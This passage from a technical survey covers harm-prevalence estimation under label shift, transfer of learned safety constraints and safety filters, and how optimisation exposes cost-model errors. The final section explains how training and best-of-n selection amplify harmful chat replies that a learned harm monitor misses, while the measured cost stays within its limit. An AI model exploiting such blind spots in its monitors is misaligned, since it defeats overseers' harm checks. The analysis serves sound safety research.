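0.010 w₁ + 0.855 w₀ = 0.78

The solution is w₁ = 2 for harmful inputs and w₀ ≈ 0.89 for harmless ones. The share of harmful inputs has doubled, from 10% to 20%, although the flag rate rose by only 63%.

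With two classes, the same calculation reduces to

prevalence = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

and (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) is again 0.20. Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests.

The raw flag rate is a poor estimate of prevalence. With these error rates, the two are equal only when a third of inputs are harmful. Below that, false alarms outnumber missed cases, so the flag rate exceeds prevalence. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that language models asked to judge single sentences often flagged 60–70% of them as harmful, when the true share in the datasets was 10–40%.

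### Correcting scores and reading flags

A classifier's scores also depend on prevalence. If they are calibrated on source data, half of the source inputs that score 0.50 are harmful. In the target, where harm is more common, more than half of such inputs are. Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

target odds = source odds × [p_T/(1 − p_T)] / [p_S/(1 − p_S)]

The prior odds of harm rose from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, equal to w₁/w₀. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 2.25 and the corrected score is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. An operator who keeps the threshold at 0.50 after the correction will flag every input whose original score was above about 0.31. This catches more harm but raises more false alarms, so the 90% and 5% rates no longer apply. Any later prevalence estimate must use either flags from the original threshold or newly measured rates.

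Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier, giving each harmful source example a weight of 2 and each harmless one a weight of 0.89. Correcting the scores takes less computation, and Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, warn that weighted retraining may not work well for large neural networks. Neither approach adds information about harm. The score correction multiplies the odds for all inputs by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change.

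When prevalence changes, so does the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, even if the scores and threshold stay the same. In the source, this share, the precision, is 0.090/0.135, or 67%. It rises to 82% at 20% prevalence, and falls to 15% at 1% and below 2% at 0.1%. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms might conclude that the classifier has deteriorated when only the prevalence has dropped. The share of unflagged inputs that are harmful also changes, rising from 1.2% in the source to 2.6% at 20% prevalence, even though the classifier still misses 10% of harmful inputs.

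### A new kind of harm

Now suppose prevalence again rises to 20%, but all of the harm is of a new kind, such as requests in a coded slang that the training data lacked. The classifier detects only 30% of it. The flag rate is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10%, and the formula gives an estimated prevalence of (0.10 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 6%. This is about two fifths below the original prevalence, although the true prevalence has doubled.

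| Case | True prevalence | Detection rate | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence | Missed harm, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 90% | 13.5% | 10% | 1% |
| More of the familiar harm | 20% | 90% | 22% | 20% | 2% |
| New harm, rarely detected | 20% | 30% | 10% | 5.9% | 14% |
| New harm, detected about half the time | 20% | 47.5% | 13.5% | 10% | 10.5% |

In the last row, the flag rate and the estimate are the same as on the source, but the classifier misses more than ten times as much harm. A test that raises an alarm when predictions change would not detect this.

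In the third row, correcting the scores makes matters worse because the classifier becomes more lenient when the rate of harm has doubled. The estimated prior odds fall to 0.56 times their original value, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.36, and a threshold of 0.50 on the corrected scores lets through everything that originally scored below 0.64.

The flag rate is 10% with either 5.9% familiar harm or 20% new harm, so it can't be used to distinguish these situations, which is the two-worlds problem again. With two classes and a yes-or-no prediction, the equations have an exact solution for almost any classifier, so a false assumption never produces a poor fit. The only warning is an impossible estimate. If the classifier missed all of the new harm, for example, the flag rate would be 4%, which is below the false alarm rate, and the estimated prevalence would be −1.2%. Lipton and colleagues set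 negative weights to zero before retraining, since a negative weight would reward errors on those examples. That is sensible for training, but someone monitoring harm should examine a negative estimate before setting it to zero, because it may be either sampling noise or the only visible sign of a new kind of harm.

Lipton and colleagues also propose a check that uses more than the predictions. It reweights the source inputs by the estimated w and compares their average features with those of the target inputs. If label shift holds, any difference should be about the size of sampling error. This could expose the coded slang if the features capture it. Features from the harm classifier may not capture it, since a classifier often misses a harmful input because its features resemble those of harmless ones.

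A different mix of known harms is easier to handle. If the classifier can distinguish threats from self-harm, for example, developers can treat them as separate classes, each with its own column in C and its own weight. A new kind of harm has no column, but research on open-set label shift allows the target data to contain a class that the source data lacks. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) estimates the size of that class with confidence intervals. Its estimates are reliable if its statistical model of the data is correct and the known classes still look as they did before. Even then, someone has to read examples from the new class to learn whether they are harmful.

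### Weak classifiers and rare harm

When label shift does hold, the estimate can still be too noisy to use. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate standard error. In the notation used here, with p for the estimated prevalence, m for the missed-harm rate, f for the false alarm rate and r for the flag rate, it is

√( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² m(1 − m)/n₁ ) / (1 − m − f)

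where n is the number of target inputs, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful examples. The denominator is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, a quantity called Youden's J.

With 10,000 target inputs, 900 harmless examples and 100 harmful ones, the estimate in the example is 20%, with a 95% margin of about ±2 percentage points. A much worse classifier, with 30% detection and 20% false alarms, would also flag 22% of the target inputs, and the formula would again give 20%. But the margin would be ±29 points, because J drops from 0.85 to 0.10. At J = 0, the classifier flags harmful and harmless inputs equally often, so its flag rate doesn't depend on prevalence.

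C is then singular, meaning it has no inverse. Its determinant is p_S(1 − p_S)J, so a weak classifier or a source with very little harm can make it nearly singular. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error in w grows with 1/σ², where σ is smaller the closer C is to singular. If σ falls below a threshold, their algorithm makes no correction. They recommend labeling equal numbers of each class when annotators can choose which classes to label.

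Rare harm causes a second problem, because a tiny change in the false alarm rate can affect the estimate more than all of the actual harm does. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1% and the false alarm rate drifts from 5% to 5.1%. The estimate more than doubles, to 0.22%, though the rate of harm has not changed. More target data does not help, since the error comes from using an outdated false alarm rate.

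Lee and colleagues also compare the correction with counting harm in a labelled random sample. For a judge that is 95% accurate on both classes, their condition implies that the correction has lower variance only if the prevalence of harm is between about 6% and 94%. Below about 6%, the same labels are better used to count harm directly in the target distribution, which also removes the need to assume label shift.

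### Expectation maximisation

Black box shift estimation treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same flag. Expectation maximisation, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002, uses the scores themselves. It starts from the source prevalence, corrects every target score by the ratio of prior odds, takes the average corrected score as the new prevalence estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The final estimate is the prevalence that makes the observed scores most likely.

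In the running example, suppose the classifier gives only two scores, 0.667 to flagged inputs and 0.012 to the rest. These are the true shares of harm in those groups on the source. The estimates go from 10% to 15.6%, 18.4% and 19.5%, and converge to 20%, the same answer as before. Garg, Wu and colleagues show that, more generally, black box shift estimation is roughly equivalent to the likelihood method with the scores reduced to one value per predicted class.

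The method depends on calibration. If the classifier gave flagged inputs a score of 0.95 instead of 0.667, the estimate would settle at about 24% on the target. Even without any shift, it would be 14.6% on source data where the true figure is 10%. Black box shift estimation would be unaffected, because it uses measured error rates and doesn't need scores to be accurate probabilities. Garg and colleagues split the likelihood method's error into a part due to limited target data, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a part due to miscalibration, which doesn't.

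The finer scores are worth using when they are well calibrated. Garg and colleagues recalibrated the scores on labelled source data, then compared methods on synthetic data and two sets of small images. The likelihood method had between a half and a tenth of the mean squared error of the confusion-matrix methods, depending on the size of the shift. For a harm model, recalibration corrects overconfidence about familiar harm, but it cannot calibrate scores for kinds of harm missing from the source data.

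### Bayesian versions

Solving Cw = μ gives a single estimate, even when the data barely constrain it. Ziegler and Czyż instead compute a probability distribution over the possible prevalences, treating both the error rates and the prevalence as uncertain. The estimated prevalences cannot be negative, and a nearly singular C produces a wide distribution instead of an unstable estimate, which is an advantage with small samples. But the distribution's width reflects only uncertainty within the model, so with plenty of data the distribution would be narrow and centred on 6% for the new kind of harm.

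Later versions mostly target problems with many classes. The method in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) shares information between similar classes, such as cars and buses. On a dataset with 100 image classes, this cut the total error in the estimated shares from 1.62 to 0.22. The error of 2.10 listed for expectation maximisation, one of the comparison methods, is suspect because two sets of shares that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2. Sharing information between classes has little benefit for a classifier with only two, harmful and harmless.

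*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) adapts its prior assumptions about class shares to the data. It reports up to 40% lower divergence from the true shares than earlier methods, or up to 12% lower for a version that handles streaming data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) updates the estimated prevalence after each input and consistently beats expectation maximisation on two image datasets. Both methods assume that each class keeps its appearance after the shift, so their gains in precision offer no protection when that assumption is false.

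### Prevalence that keeps changing

The rate of harm in a deployed classifier's inputs may change from day to day, so its operators have to choose how much past data to use when estimating it. With 100 inputs a day and the example's error rates, a prevalence estimate based on one day's flag rate has a margin of about ±10 percentage points from sampling noise. Pooling 30 days reduces this to ±1.7 points, but the estimate then describes the average over the past month and reacts slowly to a sudden rise.

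*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this without fixing a window in advance. In each round, its algorithm estimates the class shares from a few unlabelled inputs by black box shift estimation. It then estimates the classifier's current loss by weighting the loss on each source class by that class's estimated share, and adjusts the classifier to reduce that loss. The algorithm runs several copies in parallel, some adapting quickly and some slowly, and gives more weight to those that have done well.

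The guarantee limits expected regret, the total extra loss compared with using the best classifier for each round. Over T rounds, this regret grows no faster than V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V adds up the changes in class shares from one round to the next. The bound on the average regret per round therefore scales with (V/T)^(1/3). If prevalence moves only once, from 10% to 20%, V is 0.2 and the average regret shrinks towards zero as T grows. If it jumps by that much every round, V grows as fast as T and the bound on the average never shrinks. Bai and colleagues also assume that no new classes appear. If the new harm from the table arrived, the algorithm would adapt as if the rate of harm had fallen, and its guarantee would not apply.

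### LLM judges and platform-wide harm rates

Researchers have recently applied the two-class formula to language models that grade other models' outputs. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge whose error rates stayed fixed while the share of correct answers differed between the labelled examples and the test set. The formula remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative that adds the average labelling error to the judge's raw score, became biased. On human votes comparing chatbots, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. The labelled examples were a random tenth of the same data, so this result shows that the intervals work but provides little evidence about how they perform under shift.

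*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between the models it evaluates. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and a third model judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

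The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A developer who compares the harmfulness of two chat models with one classifier runs the same risk if the classifier detects harm more easily in one model's writing style. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, which can warn of this problem but doesn't always. On maths questions, the differences in J were compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear gap between two models that were practically tied.

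In many applications, researchers cannot check the assumption so closely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point, measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs, and used those rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The paper states that this correction assumes constant error rates across all of those pairs.

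Pinterest uses the formula to measure harm directly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples content every day, labels it with a language model and estimates the share of views that went to policy-violating content. The system reports the uncorrected rate by default. The team switches to the corrected rate when the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's disagreement with human reviewers could be mistaken for a real trend.

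Dobi and colleagues re-estimate the error rates on recent content, which addresses the main weakness of the source-based formula. They also treat sudden rises in the measured rate as suspect until people have checked them, because when harm is rare, labelling errors mostly push that rate up. But a new harm that the labeller seldom recognises produces little or no rise, so checking the rises won't find it.

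### When prevalence and inputs change together

Most methods for estimating class shares have been developed for label shift alone. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that covariate shift and concept shift have received much less attention. RLSbench tests label shift combined with changes in the inputs. It uses 14 datasets whose inputs already differ between source and target, including online comments labelled for toxicity and grouped by the demographic groups they mention. It then resamples the target to change the class shares by varying amounts, which gives 560 pairs of source and target.

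Garg, Erickson and colleagues tested 13 domain adaptation methods on these pairs. Many beat an ordinary classifier trained on the source when class shares barely changed, but nearly all did worse than it when the shares changed a lot. These findings extend Zhao and colleagues' earlier result on domain-adversarial networks to other families of methods, including ones that train on a classifier's own predicted labels.

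Two corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy. The first balances the classes during training, using true labels for the source and predicted labels for the target. The second estimates the target's class shares, assuming pure label shift, and uses them to reweight the final scores. Together they often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when class shares changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same. On the text datasets, an ordinary source classifier with reweighted scores was the simplest option and the best overall.

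So the correction can help even when its assumption is only roughly true. How much it helps depends on how the inputs within each class change, and Garg and colleagues say there is still no mathematical account of this. Their benchmark scores classifiers by accuracy. If harm becomes rarer, reweighting can raise accuracy by making the classifier flag fewer inputs, so a higher score on the toxicity data could come with a higher missed-harm rate.

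## Moving a learned constraint to new dynamics and rewards

Label shift changes only how often familiar cases occur. A robot that is given a heavier body, moved to a slippery floor or sent to a new destination can reach states it never visited before, and it may now get more reward by going there. The HΔH bound covers such changes but still includes λ, which can't be measured. Researchers therefore mostly study the narrower question of whether a learned constraint still works when the dynamics or rewards change but the true constraint does not.

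### Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid

When an expert gives up reward, inverse constrained reinforcement learning treats this as evidence of a constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) gives the example of an expert who takes the longer of two bridges because a lion, which the simulator omits, is standing on the shorter one.

To make this precise, write Q_r(s, a) for the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves like the expert. Write V_r(s) for the total if it behaves like the expert throughout. The difference is the reward advantage:

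A_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s)

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sign of A_r to decide which actions get an added cost. If A_r is positive, the expert could have earned more reward by taking the action. If the expert never takes it, the action must break the constraint, so the learned cost function has to give it a higher expected future cost than the expert's own behaviour. If A_r is zero or negative, the expert had no reason to take the action, so it gets no added cost.

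The argument holds only if the expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows. If a driver avoided a fast, safe road out of habit, that road would look forbidden.

Even with a perfect expert, many cost functions fit the same data. Under a hard constraint, the size of the cost is arbitrary, since costs of 1 and 100 both rule an action out. The data also doesn't reveal hazards that offer no reward. If a pit lies in a corner that no good route crosses, the expert's path is the same whether or not the pit has a cost.

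A less obvious ambiguity comes from potential shaping. Pick any number φ(s) for each state and replace c(s, a) with

c(s, a) + φ(s) − γ E[φ(s')]

where s' is the next state. Over an endless run the added terms cancel, apart from φ at the starting state. Every policy's total cost therefore moves by the same amount, and the policies keep their ranking. But the expectation uses the source dynamics. Suppose φ is 10 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, γ is 0.7, and an action slips into that cell 5% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. Each use of the action in the target then adds 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.35 to the learned cost, although its true cost has not changed. Two cost functions that no source data could tell apart may favour different policies after the move.

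Anwar and colleagues choose the candidate that forbids the fewest actions. They train a classifier whose output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. In each round, they train a policy under the current constraints and compare its runs with the expert's. They then lower the classifier's output for pairs that appear only in the policy's runs and raise it for pairs that appear in the expert's, while an extra term in the objective pulls all outputs towards 1. This keeps the robot from becoming overcautious, but the classifier also labels as safe any hazard that the expert had no reason to approach.

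### An explicit cost or a penalty in the reward

A simpler method learns a correction to the reward instead of a cost function. The correction makes the expert's behaviour the best available, and new policies are then trained on the corrected reward. Yue and colleagues show why this can fail when the correction is transferred to a new setting, using an agent that chooses between two paths. The first path passes through an unsafe state and earns a reward of 2. The second, which the expert takes, is safe and earns 1.

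The method learns a penalty of 1 + β for the unsafe state, where β can be any positive number. In the target environment, wind and higher rewards change the two paths' returns to 2 + β and 1 − β. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the totals are as follows.

| | Unsafe path | Safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Source reward | 2 | 1 |
| Source reward after the penalty | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target reward | 2.5 | 0.5 |
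| Target reward after the penalty | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent takes the safe path in the source environment and the unsafe one in the target. Any penalty above 1 is consistent with the expert's choice, but keeping the agent on the safe path in the target requires a penalty above 2, and the demonstrations contain no information about this higher threshold. An explicit hard constraint rules out the unsafe state regardless of the reward.

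The correction amounts to −λc, with the Lagrange multiplier λ frozen at a value that was high enough to enforce the cost limit in the source environment. With an explicit cost function, developers can instead rerun constrained training in the target environment, where λ rises until the learned cost is back within its limit, however much reward the unsafe path now yields.

Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four gridworlds of 7 × 7 cells, where an agent walks to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for entering a forbidden cell. In the source environments, 5% of the agent's actions were random and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the targets, 10% were random and the reward was 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four gridworlds, respectively. Policies trained on the corrected reward had costs above zero in the targets, while the costs of policies trained with the explicit cost function converged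 to zero.

They also raised the goal's reward in the first gridworld from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2, with a small cost limit of 0.015 and no change in dynamics. The reward correction kept the agent within the limit up to a reward of 1.4 and failed from 1.6 up. The explicit cost function worked at all six values.

These tests favour explicit costs because a fixed penalty cannot offset a larger goal reward, and the forbidden cells did not move. A test on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changed the target environment less, multiplying rewards by 1.1 and adding a little noise to the robot's observations. The reward correction again failed to prevent violations. Yue and colleagues report that the explicit cost function generalised better, though they used only three random seeds.

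Learning an explicit cost takes more data than learning a reward correction. The upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ for the reward correction and 1/(1 − γ)⁶ for the explicit cost. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is about 11 at γ = 0.7, the value used in the gridworlds, and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. It arises because the method has to estimate A_r accurately enough to determine its sign. The bound also grows as the smallest nonzero advantage shrinks, since a forbidden shortcut that saves almost nothing is hard to distinguish from a pointless detour. These are upper bounds, so the difference in practice may be much smaller.

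### Where the guarantee stops

Yue and colleagues prove that, under a hard constraint, an accurately learned cost function keeps the target policy out of a region they call G. G contains the forbidden state-action pairs that would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both the source and the target.

With a soft constraint, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a shortcut crosses a cell with a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8, leaving out discounting because it scales all these figures equally. Any learned cost above 0.8 keeps the agent off the shortcut in the source, so 0.85 fits the data. In the target, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, so the shortcut's expected learned cost falls to 0.765, within the limit, while its expected true cost is 0.9, still above it. The constraint gap for this route was larger in the source (0.15 compared with 0.135), but it did no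 harm there because both costs were above the limit.

Hazards outside G are a more serious problem. If the goal moves to the far side of the pit in the corner, the highest-reward route may run through the pit. The pit was always there and the true constraint has not changed, but the expert had no reason in the source environment to show that the pit was dangerous. The learned cost of entering it is zero, so the agent walks in without any warning. A hazard that exists only in the target is outside G for the same reason.

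The theory also assumes that the source and target share one list of states and actions. A gridworld can satisfy this because a forbidden cell keeps its coordinates. A robot with a camera has no such list. If it learned to avoid yellow tape, its cost function may give any score to a red cone. Without labels or a further assumption, this is another case of the two-worlds problem.

A second theorem concerns lost reward. A cost function that forbids everything except the expert's own path would be safe but useless, so Yue and colleagues bound how badly a learned one can distort the choice of policy in the target:

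ε = (2/η) · max(d² sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/σ)

Here ε is the shortfall of the truly best policy when policies are scored by reward minus weighted learned cost, and ε₁ is the same shortfall with the new rewards but the old dynamics. The distance d is between the true and learned costs, ignoring differences that are only potential shaping in the target. The angle θ measures how much the two sets of dynamics differ in what counts as shaping. If the dynamics are the same, θ and the first term are both zero.

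This theorem requires the true constraint to be the same in source and target. It also requires policies that visit every permitted state with nonzero probability, and the constants η and σ depend on how much those policies explore. σ shrinks exponentially as γ approaches 1. With net rewards of up to 1, an exploration weight of 1 and γ = 0.99, it is below e^−200, so the bound is uninformative unless ε₁ is almost zero. The theorem is more useful for showing which differences matter than for certifying a particular robot.

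### Transfer between robots and objects

Despite these limits, learned constraints have transferred well in experiments with more complex robots. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of the region x < −3. They used it to train an Ant with two disabled legs and a Point robot that earned reward for moving in a circle. For the Point robot, they retrained the constraint on position alone, because the Ant's other inputs described its own body. Over five seeds, both new robots performed as well as experts.

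Two comparison methods also reached zero cost in this test, but their robots earned less reward than one trained with no constraint. These methods' constraints forbade so much that the robots could not do their tasks. One of the methods had matched the main method on the original Ant, so good results in the source environment did not show which constraint would transfer. A low violation count in the target environment also does not show that a constraint has transferred unless the robot completes its task.

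Chirra and colleagues tried a similar transfer with a cost function learned from feedback. They trained it on runs of a Point robot, using the robot's distance readings for goals, boundaries and obstacles but not its speed or acceleration. They then froze the cost function and trained Doggo, a four-legged robot, from scratch on the same task.

| Task | Measure | True cost function | Transferred cost function |
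|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Goal | True cost (limit 40) | 40.86 | 37.31 |
| Goal | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |

The transferred cost function was at least as safe as the true one but yielded less reward. On Goal, the difference in cost is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it may be noise. A script with access to the true cost gave all the feedback. The obstacles produced the same kind of distance readings for both robots, so the experiment tested transfer to a new robot in a familiar environment.

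In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) changed the object instead of the robot. A simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15°. The developers knew which features the task reward could depend on, but not the reward itself. Not knowing the reward makes the constraint more ambiguous, because many pairs of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations.

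Their algorithm first learns one overall reward that explains the expert's behaviour. It then finds the task reward that accounts for as much of that behaviour as possible, and treats the remainder as the constraint. In the new setting, developers combine this constraint with a new task reward, set the constraint's limit to the highest cost seen in the demonstrations, and train a policy again with an adjustable λ.

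Jang and colleagues learned the constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested it in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half of the environments used start and goal positions similar to the demonstrations, and the rest used random ones. The method succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. With objects not used in training, it beat the next best method by up to 72 percentage points. Several other methods did about equally well on positions similar to the demonstrations but much worse with new objects. Their learned constraints still contained parts of the original task, which conflicted with the new task.

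The researchers repeated the test on a real robot arm, using 16 demonstrations with a bar, and the arm carried a T-shaped object without large tilts. The arm had first practised with the real object for about two hours, so the result does not show that a first attempt would be safe. Both the simulated and the real system measured the object's tilt directly. A new shape changed how easily the tray could keep the object upright, but a 15° tilt meant the same for every shape. The success rate could have been very different if the cost model had needed to judge from raw images whether an unfamiliar object was about to fall.

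### Training a policy for changed dynamics

A policy trained with a correct constraint can still be unsafe when the dynamics change. For example, a robot that has learned to brake one metre before an obstacle may hit it if the floor is more slippery. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) prepare for such changes by disturbing the agents' actions during training.

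A policy called the guide first trains in a simulator, where collisions do no harm. It gets a bonus for moving around, subject to a limit on cost, and has no other task. In one version, each action is a weighted average of the guide's choice and random noise, which imitates the effect of an unexpected mass or friction. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task in the target environment. The student acts until the cost signal rises above zero, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the run.

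They prove that for any bounded set of target dynamics there is a distance δ such that a policy safe under all dynamics within δ of the source is also safe in the target. The proof requires that the cost limit in the source be no higher than in the target, and that a mapping from target states to source states preserve expected future costs. But developers do not know δ when they train the guide, and if δ is large, there may be no policy that is safe under all dynamics within that distance.

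Zubia and colleagues measured the guides' costs under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value. The table gives the highest expected cost over all 64.

| Training task | Cost limit | No noise | Noise weight 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable vases | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 |

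Noise brought the worst case within the limit in the first task, improved it in the second but not enough to meet the limit, and worsened it in the third. In the third task, a weight of 0.12 did far better, with a worst case of 89.7. However, each figure comes from a single batch of guides, and Zubia and colleagues warn against ranking noise levels from these results.

A robust guide also does not always help a student learn. For example, a policy that stands still is safe under any dynamics, but it cannot help a student reach a goal. But in one demanding test, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, a guide trained with noise let a student learn with almost no excess cost from the start.

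This method assumes that the cost signal is correct in both training and the target. If a learned cost function supplied this signal and missed a new hazard, the signal would stay at zero and the guide would never take over.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate the new dynamics while the robot is running. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed functions that it learned in advance, and it refits the weights to the robot's latest movements. Near a hazard, a shield samples several possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores it:

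safety score = predicted safety measure − 2LΓ

The safety measure could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. L limits how fast that measure can change with the state, and Γ is a margin based on recent prediction errors. If L is 1 and the predicted distance is 0.5, an action scores 0.3 and passes when Γ is 0.1, but scores −0.1 and fails when Γ is 0.3. If no action passes, the robot takes the one with the highest score.

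During training, gravity, mass, friction and two other parameters varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values outside that range (0.15–0.3 and 1.7–2.5) and more obstacles. Across four tasks and two robots, combining the shield with a safety term in training gave a better balance of reward and violations than six standard algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true parameters. The shield had to check actions on about 7–29% of steps.

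The proof bounds the average violation rate by δ + ε̄(1 − δ). Here δ is the rate at which predictions miss by more than Γ, set to 2% in the experiments, and ε̄ accounts for moments when the robot does not select a safe action. The bound is 2% when ε̄ = 0 and rises to 11.8% when ε̄ = 0.1. Kwon and colleagues note that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

They also assume that the form of the cost function is known, so the margin covers errors in predicting where the robot will be, but not errors in judging whether that place is dangerous. They name "false confidence" when the method's assumptions don't hold as a primary risk.

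### Learned safety filters

A robot that works from camera images often has no distance formula to rely on. Recent safety filters therefore learn both parts. A world model compresses images into a latent state z, a short list of numbers, and predicts how z will change after each action. A classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe runs gives each latent state a margin l(z), which is negative for failures. The filter then learns a safety value

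V(z) = min(l(z), max over actions of V(z'))

which is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. When the predicted value falls to a threshold, a backup policy takes control. V is a learned stand-in for the true constraint, with the sign reversed so that low values mean danger. It can be wrong because of the classifier, the world model or both.

Unfamiliar states tend to get values that are too high. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes UNISafe, a filter that treats these states as unsafe. It measures how much several prediction models disagree about the next state, adds this uncertainty to the state description, and plans to avoid both known failures and states with high disagreement. In one demonstration, the filter supervised a person steering a robot through a game of Jenga.

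This works only if the models disagree when they are wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 runs on normal ground. The test added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Every model in the ensemble had learned the normal speed, so they all made the same mistake and disagreement stayed low across the whole area. The car collided under UNISafe and also under a filter that compares the safety value with its own training target, because the value and the target came from the same wrong model.

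Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. They turn the recent errors into a radius around the next prediction and use the lowest safety value within that radius. The radius grows after an error larger than expected and shrinks otherwise. In the slippery zone the errors rose, the lowest value fell, and the backup policy steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal report that their method had significantly fewer failures than earlier filters in simulation and on hardware, and still completed tasks.

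A proof shows that, with high probability, errors exceed the radius on only a limited share of steps, but it assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the runs used to set the maximum radius. A sudden patch of ice could break that assumption, and the filter reacts only after the first bad prediction.

Some failures also occur when prediction error is low. Suppose a robot approaches a kind of glass table that was not in its training data. The world model may predict the approach accurately, so the radius stays small, while the classifier gives the collision a safe margin. Pessimism about the next state cannot correct this if the classifier also labels every nearby state safe.

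## How optimising a policy exposes errors in the cost function

The transfer failures described so far began with a change in the robot, its surroundings or its task. Training the policy can cause a similar failure even when all of these stay fixed, because it changes how often each behaviour occurs.

Suppose a chat model is trained to maximise a helpfulness reward under a learned limit on harm. Harmful replies can earn more reward. For example, Dai and colleagues describe a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer ranks as more helpful, and a refusal ranks as safer. The cost model catches most harmful replies, and training makes these rarer because each incurs the penalty λĉ. A harmful reply that the cost model misses incurs no penalty, so training makes it more common if it earns more reward than the harmless replies. The next batch then contains more missed harm, but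 its average learned cost is still within the limit, so λ does not rise.

Further training can also lead the policy to replies unlike any in the labelled data, and the reward model may give high scores to poor replies of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) lists this as one of two common explanations for why reward models fail during training. The other is that the reward model has learned a spurious correlation, such as a link between length and quality.

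### Choosing the best of n

Missed harm can become common even without any new kinds of reply. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate replies are harmful. The cost model catches 490 of them, misses 10 and raises no false alarms, so its missed-harm rate is 2% and its accuracy is 99.9%. It accepts 9,510 replies. A developer then draws n accepted replies at random and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. If every harmful reply earns more than every harmless one, the chosen reply is harmful whenever the draw includes at least one of the ten:

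P(harm) = 1 − (1 − 10/9,510)^n

| Accepted replies compared (n) | Chosen reply is harmful | Chosen reply is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 65.1% | 0% |

If every accepted reply has a learned cost of zero, the average learned cost of the chosen replies is zero at every n. All four rows use the same candidates and cost model and differ only in how strong the selection is.

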